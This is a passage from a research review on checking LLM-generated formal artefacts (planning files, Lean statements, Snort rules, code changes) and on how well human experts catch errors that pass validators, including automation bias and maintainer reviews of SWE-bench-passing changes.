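A parser cannot detect a missing precondition, so other researchers have looked for feedback about meaning. Guan and colleagues (2023) had people correct the models' planning files. Mahdavi and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with an environment that tested whether plans worked. Their method needs a working version of the true domain, which most users don't have.

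Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, needed less information from the true domain. They used two kinds of feedback:

- **Plans.** The plan validator VAL runs a few plans that are known to be correct in the model's domain file. The feedback identifies an action that could not run or a goal that the plan did not reach.
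- **Landmarks.** A landmark here is a set of actions of which every correct plan must contain at least one. If a planner using the model's file finds a plan with none of them, the feedback names the missing actions.

To score a file, Oswald and colleagues compared it with a reference domain in both directions:

```
score = ( share of reference plans that work in the new domain
        + share of new-domain plans that work in the reference ) / 2
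```

Suppose the new domain omits the rule that the robot's arm must be empty to pick up a block. Removing a precondition cannot stop a correct plan from running, so the first share is 100% and plan feedback can never reveal the omission. The second share falls because the new domain also allows plans in which the arm picks up a second block while holding the first, and these fail in the reference. Landmarks can reveal the omission if it lets a plan skip a necessary action.

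The table shows GPT-5 mini's results from 160 runs per method across eight domains. In the random method, the model received one randomly chosen message at a time. The search method tried several messages and continued from the most promising file.

| Feedback | Average score, random | Perfect files, random | Average score, search | Perfect files, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17 | – | – |
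| Plans | 64% | 31 | 68% | 28 |
| Landmarks | 71% | 35 | 72% | 27 |
| Both | 67% | 32 | 71% | 34 |

The construction stage had already repaired syntax errors, so the 17 perfect files in the first row came from runs whose output parsed. Feedback roughly doubled the number of perfect files, but at least 125 of 160 still differed from the reference. Combining the two kinds of feedback was not clearly better than using landmarks alone. DeepSeek's chat model gained less, producing 13 perfect files without feedback and 11 to 22 with it.

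With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5 mini produced at least one perfect file for every domain in 20 runs, but a user without the reference could not tell which of the 20 files were perfect. The plans and landmarks also came from the reference domain. Somebody who knows the task could instead write a few correct plans by hand, but these would also fail to reveal missing preconditions.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, by Rosa, Santos and colleagues, studied problem files written for a correct domain file that was supplied. The loop accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain and led to a plan that VAL confirmed. A second language model, the critic, also had to judge the file faithful to the description. The model writing the file had up to three attempts. The table covers 60 problems involving time or numerical quantities, with one worked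 example in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted at first | Accepted after repair | Matched the reference at first | Matched after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.7% | 73.3% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3% | 100% | 20.0% | 21.7% |

Newer models passed nearly every check, but few of their files matched the reference. Some mismatches were real errors, such as missing starting quantities or no statement of what the plan should minimise. A planner can still find a valid plan without that statement, but the plan may be needlessly slow or expensive.

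Other mismatches were harmless, because two files can describe the same problem differently. For some simpler domains, Rosa and colleagues had a program that tests whether two files are equivalent. On one set of these domains, when Claude Opus 4.7 was given no worked example, all of its final files were equivalent to the reference, although only 76.7% matched it in structure. They had no such program for the problems in the table, so the true error rate is between the share of files rejected and the share that did not match the reference.

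The critic was unreliable both when it accepted files and when it rejected them. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. False rejections send correct files back for repair, which may explain why repair by GPT-4.1 mini reduced the share of files that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7% on a set of logistics, depot and satellite problems.

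### A valid proof of the wrong statement

In the earlier benchmark task of sorting numbers and removing duplicates, an empty list always met the specification. Plain sorting is an example of how much a specification has to include to prevent this.

Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order, with no number larger than the one after it. This program satisfies the specification:

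```
sort(list):
    return an empty list
```

An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is short and valid. Some of the obvious additions to the specification do not solve the problem. The table shows what a wrong program could return for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Specification | A wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
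| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input | None |

Only the last specification forces the output to be 1, 3, 3. Before asking for a proof, the developer can look for weaknesses in the others by testing each specification on an input with several outputs known to be wrong and checking that it rejects them. This takes little effort, but the third specification would pass if nobody tried a list with repeated numbers.

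A statement can also be wrong because the formal language uses familiar symbols differently. Lean, a widely used proof language and checker, has a type for natural numbers, which cannot be negative, so subtraction in this type stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. If a developer uses this type for the balance of a bank account, Lean will accept a proof that the balance minus any withdrawal is never below zero, even if the bank allows overdrafts.

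When a mistake makes a statement too strong, the model keeps failing to prove it, so the mistake is easier to notice. A mistake that makes the statement too weak can help the output pass by making the proof easier.

### Diagnosing wrong formal statements

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the mistakes models make when translating math problems from ordinary language into Lean. They reviewed about 2,000 mistranslations and sorted the errors into 28 types. Some types change the logic, such as confusing "and" with "or". Others misstate the conditions, such as omitting the requirement that a variable be positive or starting a sum at the wrong number. The rest come from Lean's conventions, including subtraction that stops at zero.

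Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors into correct Lean statements to produce enough examples, and only statements that compiled were kept. Most of these were used to train a small model, FormalRx-8B, and 7,030 examples were held out for testing. Each model had to decide whether a statement matched the original problem and, if not, classify the error, locate it and correct it.

| Model | Wrong statements caught | Right statements rejected (approximate) | Errors located | Statements corrected |
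|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | 83.6% | 18% | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 22% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% | 27% | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.8% | over 90% | 40.7% | 59.2% |

The rejection rates can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report. They matter because the F1 score, the main measure for the first task, is misleading here. About three-quarters of the test statements were wrong, so a program that rejected every statement would have an F1 score of about 0.86. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected nearly all of them and scored 0.858, not far behind FormalRx-8B's 0.881.

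FormalRx-8B's clearest advantage was in naming the type of error, where it scored 0.71 to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.48. But it had been trained on these 28 types, while the other models saw them only in the prompt. An error's location and correction are probably more useful to a repair loop than its type, and the models were nearly equal on those two tasks.

The results are weaker for errors that arose naturally. On ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark of mistranslations that human experts identified, FormalRx-8B caught 65% of the wrong statements and GPT-5 mini caught 68%. When GPT-5 mini rejected a statement, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 55% for FormalRx-8B. Inserted errors come from a predefined list, and a model trained on that list may miss other kinds of errors.

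A loop could use such a diagnosis as its repair prompt when a statement compiles but appears to mean the wrong thing. The diagnosis is a language model's judgement, so it would be much less reliable than a counterexample from a model checker. At these error rates, the loop would let through about one wrong statement in six and send a substantial minority of correct ones to repair.

### How studies measure success

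Newcomb and Ochoa's review covers 34 peer-reviewed papers from 2022 to April 2026 in which language models helped write or check formal descriptions and software diagrams. Twelve used repair loops or other repeated corrections. The review found that models commonly handled syntax well but had more trouble with meaning.

Many of the papers could not measure that difference well. Several mainly checked whether the output parsed or compiled. Others relied on the researchers' own inspection, which limited how many outputs they could examine and made the results partly subjective. Researchers tested most systems only on small, hand-picked sets of examples. Newcomb and Ochoa count 16 papers with strong or promising results and five with weak ones, but "strong" does not always refer to meaning. They list one paper that used GPT-5 among the 16 and also among those that largely did not evaluate meaning.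 Most of the models were also old, and the most recent were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

The review describes human involvement as widespread but does not count the papers that combined it with automatic checks. The person's role varied among the cases it covers. Harel and colleagues had the model write one small part of a system at a time, and each part went through both model checking and human code review. In a study by Moezkarimi and colleagues, GPT-4 translated software diagrams into a formal language, but none of its first attempts compiled, so the researchers had to correct the syntax by hand before they could run the model checker. Two other papers recommend involving a person early, while the description is still small enough to understand and mistakes are easy to correct.

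## Expert studies: what experts find after the validator, and what they miss

When researchers ask experts to mark errors in a model's output, they can count only the errors that at least one expert found. To measure what experts miss, researchers need drafts with known errors, usually ones they planted themselves. Few studies of this kind use drafts that had already passed a validator.

### Correcting planning models in plain English

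*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to divide the work. GPT-4 wrote planning models in PDDL, a validator checked their syntax, and people who knew PDDL checked whether the models were correct. The models covered 41 actions in three domains: a one-armed household robot, parcel delivery, and changing a car's tyres.

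This simplified PDDL action follows one of those in the study:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?x - object ?f - furniture)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?f) (on ?x ?f) (hand-empty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?x) (not (on ?x ?f)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The names with question marks stand for whichever object and piece of furniture the action involves. The robot must be at the furniture with an empty hand, and the object must be on the furniture. Afterwards the robot is holding the object. The action passes a syntax check, but a planner could use it to take the bottom plate from a stack, because no precondition requires the top of the object to be clear. GPT-4 left this precondition out even though it already had a way to state that one object was on top of another, from an earlier action for stacking things.

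The experts, who were graduate students, marked 59 errors in the 41 actions. Three were syntax errors and 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. The household robot had about half of the actions but 53 of the errors. The total includes minor errors, such as a precondition that another one already implies, which make a model longer without making its plans worse.

The experts then described the factual errors in ordinary English, for instance that the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it. GPT-4 corrected all 56 errors, but this took 59 messages because the expert had to repeat one correction and GPT-4 introduced a new error while making two others. When Guan and colleagues tried the same corrections with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it did not make all of them and sometimes added errors.

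The corrected models worked well for planning. The table shows success rates on 27 household tasks and 21 delivery tasks.

| Method | Household | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan, and VAL checks it against the corrected model, up to eight times | 48% | 33% |
| A conventional planner searches for a plan, using the corrected model | 95% | 100% |

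The planner failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal. The experts had to correct each action only once, and every later plan benefited. In the second row, GPT-4 often produced the same faulty plan again after receiving VAL's findings.

These experiments date from May 2023, so the error counts are a poor guide to current models. The counts also include only the errors the students marked, so the number they overlooked is unknown. The planner's success is weak evidence that they overlooked few, because a planner can find a plan at least as easily when a precondition is missing.

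### Intrusion-detection rules that compile

The students could fix most errors with one sentence each. Security experts who reviewed a different kind of artefact in 2026 thought most of the faulty ones would take much more work to correct.

An intrusion-detection system compares network traffic with a list of rules and raises an alert when a rule matches. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 downloadable models write rules for Snort, a widely used open-source system. The prompts listed the devices in a network and their known vulnerabilities, and in some scenarios included exploit code, which demonstrates how to attack a vulnerability. Snort checked whether each rule compiled. If it didn't, the model received the error messages and revised the rule, until it compiled or five corrections in a row had failed.

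The models produced 2,871 candidate rules, of which 1,863 compiled. Many of these compiled only after going through the correction loop. 54.85% of the valid rules had failed at first, though this figure appears to be for one of the six network scenarios. Llama 3.3 70B ended with one of the highest shares of valid rules, but only 21.74% of its rules were valid at the first attempt.

The researchers contacted 137 specialists to find out whether the rules made sense, and analysed the answers of ten. They took the rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which came first in their own ranking, and removed those with hallucinations or poor explanations before the review. Each expert saw a rule together with the network and its vulnerabilities, and decided whether the rule was correct and fit to adopt in that network.

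The experts judged 37.5% of the rules correct and deployable. This seems to mean 15 of 40 verdicts, because each expert apparently judged four rules. In more than 70% of cases, the experts said they would not deploy the rule exactly as it stood. They rated the effort of correcting the rules they rejected at 4.25 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. One expert said that a rule engineer would first have to research the vulnerability from scratch.

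Their most common complaint was that rules were too general. This invented rule has the same fault:

```
alert tcp any any -> any 445 (msg:"Attack on Windows file sharing"; content:"|FF|SMB"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The first part applies the rule to traffic from any address to port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. The `content` field makes Snort look for the byte FF followed by the letters SMB. Every message in version 1 of the file-sharing protocol starts with those four bytes, so on a network that uses this version, the rule raises an alert whenever somebody opens a shared file. It also raises an alert during a real attack on that version, so a test with recorded attacks would not expose the false alarms. A more useful rule would check the message type, the position of the bytes, and a sequence that occurs only in the attack.

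Other rules were wrong. One checked port 22 for a service that ran on port 2222. Another detected file-sharing traffic, but its alert text described an attack on SSH, a protocol for remote login. A third checked UDP for version 1 file-sharing traffic, which uses TCP, so it would probably never have raised an alert. Snort compiled all of these rules because its compiler has no information about the network and treats the alert text as a label.

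### Invented addresses and the limits of the study

Di Filippo and colleagues also ran an automatic hallucination check on the generated rules, which flagged any rule that contained an IP address not in the network or referred to a vulnerability unrelated to those in the prompt. It flagged 2.81% of rules when the prompt had no exploit code and 12.91% when it did. The figure in the abstract, "logic hallucinations in 12% of cases", seems to be the second of these, so its denominator would be the rules generated in scenarios with exploit code. The models produced 922 candidate rules in the two scenarios labelled that way, of which 632 compiled, but Di Filippo and colleagues do not state which of these rules the percentage covers. Either way, it covers a different set from the few rules that the experts reviewed. The check also could not detect faulty logic, such as a wrong port.

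Adding exploit code raised the average share of rules that compiled from 67.23% to 74.83%, but it also made the rules more likely to misdescribe the network. One likely reason is that exploit code contains example addresses, which models copied into their rules. The prompts also grew from about 7,500 to more than 58,000 tokens, and the weaker models handled the longer prompts poorly.

The expert results have several limits. Four of the ten participants reported only one year of experience, and all the models were downloadable, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Because the researchers filtered the rules before review, the experts probably saw better rules than the loop typically produced. The study also includes no test of the reviewed rules against real traffic, so there is no independent standard for judging the experts.

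Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that skill is critical for finding faults in complicated networks. The four participants with at least three years of experience rejected 11 of the 16 rules they reviewed, and by subtraction the other six rejected 14 of 24. The experienced group also gave more specific reasons. However, the difference in rejection rates is small enough that it could be chance, and a higher rate does not show that the experienced group judged the rules more accurately.

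### How often reviewers catch a known error

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients for doctors to check. Twenty primary-care physicians each received 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained an error. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the error.

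On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. At this rate of detection, if 22 of every 100 drafts were faulty, as in the experiment, about 15 would still be faulty when they reached patients.

The drafts were ordinary prose, which a validator could hardly have checked. There appear to be no experiments in which researchers plant errors in data records or configuration files, pass the files through a validator, and count how many of the errors experts notice. In a similar study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in four Python files and had 32 software practitioners review them, but they were studying attention and did not count the faults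 the reviewers found.

The errors in Biro's study included both false statements and harmful omissions, and the two-thirds figure covers them together. Separate detection rates for human reviewers are hard to find. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical notes, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Topaz, an expert quoted in the hospital doctors' publication The Hospitalist, makes the same point and adds that a note with a gap still reads coherently. A system that writes notes from speech also cannot include a finding that the doctor saw but never mentioned aloud. These are reasons to expect reviewers to detect omissions less often than false statements, but they do not establish how much less often.

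Review can work much better than in Biro's experiment. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are often similar-sounding words, which tend to look odd in their sentences. A language model's mistakes usually fit the surrounding text, so the same reviewers might not do as well with them.

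### Automation bias

One explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem that the automated aid did not flag. Human-factors researchers call the second an "error of omission", where "omission" refers to the reviewer's failure to catch the problem, not necessarily to something missing from the artefact. After a validator has run, a reviewer might follow the model's wrong draft, or might look less closely because the validator reported no errors.

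*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
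|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers' ratings were wrong more often than right. The table probably overstates the harm compared with working alone, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. The suggestions were also staged, and 12 wrong ones in 40 may be more than a real product would produce. Rarer errors would not necessarily be easier to catch, since each correct suggestion gives the reader more reason to trust the next one.

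Results are more favourable when the errors arise naturally. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

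Physicians who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, and physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 64.3% of the time. If physicians had shown complete automation bias, the first figure would have been close to zero.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts made more wrong changes than right ones after seeing AI advice. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, and what mattered was whether the estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The researchers report the 38 wrong switches as an automation-bias rate of about 7%. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or already agreed with the expert, so when wrong advice contradicted a correct first judgement, experts gave in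 more than 7% of the time.

### Time pressure, labels and a passed test

The pathology researchers put the experts under time pressure in some assessments. The rate of automation bias stayed at about 7%, but the errors were larger. The researchers had too little usable data to test this formally, so the finding describes only their sample.

Khojah and colleagues measured how long reviewers chose to spend on code. People wrote all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model, and different participants saw the same passage with and without the label. An eye tracker showed that reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code when it was complex. Their eye jumps between points stayed about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that the review was no more thorough. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people who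 looked longer at faulty code found more faults, so the extra time may have helped, but their own data cannot confirm it.

A validator's approval may change what a reviewer looks at. Khojah and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when the code was labeled as machine-written. A reviewer who mostly reads the tests is likely to miss errors the tests don't catch. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of approval directly by giving reviewers the same planted error with and without a notice that it had passed validation. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers reported being more reluctant to accept AI-written changes than human ones even when both had passed automatic tests, but their attitudes could differ from how carefully they read.

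Reviewers can also judge the same output differently depending on who they believe wrote it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants chose between two patches for a security flaw, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a human had written one of the patches and let them choose again. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few said its origin was the reason.

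### Explanations and sources

Many systems include an explanation with an artefact, on the assumption that it will help the reviewer find mistakes. Participants in the patch experiment preferred patches that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. But a language model can also write a clear explanation of a wrong patch, so clarity alone is a poor reason to accept a patch.

Medical trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

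*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. This would explain why they help with some artefacts and not with others. For example, when an explanation traces a time limit to the second line of a one-page procedure, the reviewer can check it in seconds, but checking whether a byte sequence identifies an attack may require studying the vulnerability first. The ten intrusion-detection experts rated the models' explanations about 3 out of 5 for usefulness.

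Showing the source beside the output should make checking easier, and Chanda and colleagues have some of the best evidence on what happens then. Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. This was useful information, because the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% where they did not. The physicians relied on it in both directions:

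| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and the physician had been wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| The AI was wrong and the physician had been right: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians were very good at spotting wrong answers when the source seemed irrelevant. When the source seemed to support a wrong answer, however, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The groups were small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see the source as supporting it, so the source may not have caused all of the changes.

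A reviewer who only checks each statement in the artefact against its source will miss omissions. Finding them requires reading the source and looking for what the artefact leaves out. No experiment appears to have compared the two directions. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Some of them treated it as a list of requirements to check the code against, which is the closest thing to reading from the source.

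### Deciding first, and checklists

*Trusting the Tool* also summarises evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. All of Chanda's physicians worked in this order, and many still abandoned right answers, so deciding first does not fully protect against wrong advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much the order helped. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that included both orders. Doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources in both orders.

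A reviewer who produced the whole artefact before looking at the draft would lose the benefit of having a draft. The reviewer could instead list the items the artefact ought to contain, such as the five steps of the break-in procedure, before opening the draft, and then compare the draft with this independent list. This suggestion is drawn from research on advice and has not itself been tested.

Evidence for checklists is thin. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes the health system's standard for clinical notes, which must be complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation (invented content). The article gives no evidence that reviewers who use the standard catch more errors. Senior physicians rated AI drafts higher than the comparison notes for completeness and about the same for concision and cohesion. The health system was planning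 a randomised trial of the drafting tool to measure note quality and time.

A checklist can do harm if the reviewer applies it too eagerly. When Tantakoun and colleagues gave a language model a checklist for reviewing planning files, the model recommended deleting conditions that the actions needed. A human expert might be more careful, but would still feel some pressure to find the things on the list.

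### Turning formal text back into plain language

People who understand a subject often cannot read the formal language that describes it. Guan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 define in English each new PDDL term it introduced, and used these definitions to translate whole actions into English. The earlier action would become something like "The robot can pick up an object if the robot is at the furniture, the object is on the furniture and the robot's hand is empty." Someone who has never seen PDDL could read that and ask how the rule applies to a stack of plates.

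In the study, GPT-4 could act on corrections in plain English, but the students who marked the errors could read PDDL, so the study does not show that people can find errors from plain English alone.

A translation back into plain language can also hide an error. If the translating model has seen the user's request, it may describe the intended artefact instead of the actual one. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) avoids this by having one model translate a formal specification into English without seeing the original requirement. A second model then judges whether the English version and the requirement guarantee the same thing. For the weak sorting specification discussed earlier, the first model should report only that the output is in order, and the second should flag the missing requirement that the output keep the input's numbers.

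Amster and Baker test such comparisons on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts. In a third of the pairs, the formal text has been rewritten without changing its meaning, so a judge cannot score well just by detecting edits. In *claimcheck* the judge is a language model. An expert could make the same comparison, reading two short English statements instead of one in English and one in formal notation, but no one has yet tested whether experts catch more errors that way.

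### A second reviewer

Biro's results allow a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer would help. The four planted errors were about equally hard to notice, since at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one and the average was only slightly higher. If two of those physicians, chosen at random, had reviewed a faulty draft separately, both would have missed its error a little over 40% of the time. Three would all have missed it about a quarter of the time. The estimate assumes that no reviewer knew the others' verdicts. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague approved the draft may well look less carefully.

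Models can serve as additional reviewers at much lower cost. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93 because they caught partly different errors. The seven missed errors were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Adding more reviewers of the same sort might not have helped find these. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up with more systems.

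False alarms can take up much of an expert's time. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models reviewed programs, some with planted bugs. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a correction, they accepted only 0.8% of the faulty programs but rejected 16.0% of the correct ones. If 10 of every 100 programs were faulty, the models would reject nearly all of the 10, along with about 14 of the 90 correct ones, so more than half of their warnings would be wrong. The explanations would make the warnings quicker to check, because they identified the planted bug in nearly every justified rejection, according to the models that graded them.

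Models also tend to repeat each other's errors, as Iyengar found with models judging mathematics answers. To counter this, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes that a model write the same specification in two formal languages, designed so that the structure of one version cannot simply carry over to the other. The same mistake is then less likely to appear in both versions, and the reviewer can check where they disagree.

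People and models seem to notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes for which human reviewers had already suggested 447 improvements. It made only 10% of the suggestions the human reviewers had made, along with many others. ChatGPT would have been a poor substitute for human review, but a model could add to one if enough of its extra suggestions are worth reading.

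Human experts are most clearly needed for errors that depend on an unwritten convention. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes an experiment with five short programs, each containing one such bug. In one, aircraft maintenance became due only when both the flying hours and the number of flight cycles had reached their limits, when either should have been enough. A reviewer can't tell from the code which rule is right. The researchers had four models from three families review programs, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how obscure the convention was. With so few programs, the range is more informative than an average. At the low end of that range, a second or third model would have approved the same mistake.

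## Records and surveys from systems in use

Records from systems in use cover real tasks, where accepting a bad artefact has real consequences. Reviewers in an experiment with planted errors don't face those consequences, but the researchers know how many errors there are, which they don't when working from records of use. Most such records come from software development, where public project sites keep each proposed change together with its test results and the reviewers' comments.

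Records from systems in use seldom include a comparison group, so they cannot show how the same work would have gone without a model or without a validator. They also leave out errors that nobody has found yet, so an accepted change counts as a success even if it contains a fault that will surface a year later.

### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would refuse

Maintainers decide which changes go into a software project. Developers submit a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer who accepts it "merges" it into the project's code.

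METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

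The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them, so a refusal partly reflects the reviewer's taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

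The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most refusals: the change did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. The first two are clearly false acceptances. Poor-quality changes violated requirements that nobody had written into the tests, and better instructions to the model might prevent much of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality.

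METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because few of the benchmark's tasks are long, but the gap between them is large.

The models were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to the reviewers as a human contributor would. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and the share for current models could be quite different.

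### What reviewers want besides a passed test

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 people who review code how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed automated checks. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of the eight kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
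| Simple cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Better performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Whether respondents would accept a code change depends more on the kind of change than on who wrote it. Hardly any would accept security-sensitive code just because it had passed its checks, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Their answers about human-written and AI-written code differ most for restructuring, where it is hard to test that nothing else has changed. The survey probably exaggerates these differences, because the question about AI came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

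Many reviewers said they now run the changes themselves and read the tests instead of trusting them. One complained that AI-written tests often check something that is true by definition. Before starting a review, about 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code.

### What project records leave out

Public records often don't show why reviewers refuse AI-written changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected pull requests by coding agents. Reviewers had abandoned 228 of them (38%). Another 188 were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work or adding a feature that nobody wanted. Only 133 had problems in the code, and 99 of those had failed the automated build or tests.

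The rejection rate of AI-generated pull requests is a poor measure of how often the code was wrong, because the records often give no clear reason for a rejection. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines 306 rejected bug fixes and finds no clear reason for 151. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), most rejected changes related to security ended without feedback or through inactivity. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers changes that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output, and finds that the maintainers closed most of them without comment.

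An acceptance rate does not show how closely people reviewed what they accepted. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) covers AI-written changes to build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Developers merged 238 of the 387 changes, most of them immediately after the automated checks passed and without edits. The researchers take this as a sign that developers trust the changes, but it could also mean that nobody read them closely.

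### From generated to accepted

A company that builds its own tools can follow every output from generation to approval. An early example is *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024). Meta's tool wrote additional tests for existing code and put each one through a series of filters. In a trial on two Instagram products, the results were:

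| Stage | Share of generated tests |
|---|---|
| The test compiled | 75% |
| It also passed every time | 57% |
| It also covered code that no earlier test had covered | 25% |

About 25% of the tests generated by Meta's tool passed all three filters, and engineers saw only those. In separate company events, engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations. If both rates applied to the same tests, about 18 of every 100 generated tests would have reached Meta's codebase.

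The filters removed far more tests than the engineers did, but the engineers still rejected about a quarter of those that remained. The second filter keeps a test only if the current code passes it, so the remaining tests can catch future regressions but cannot reveal a bug that the code already has.

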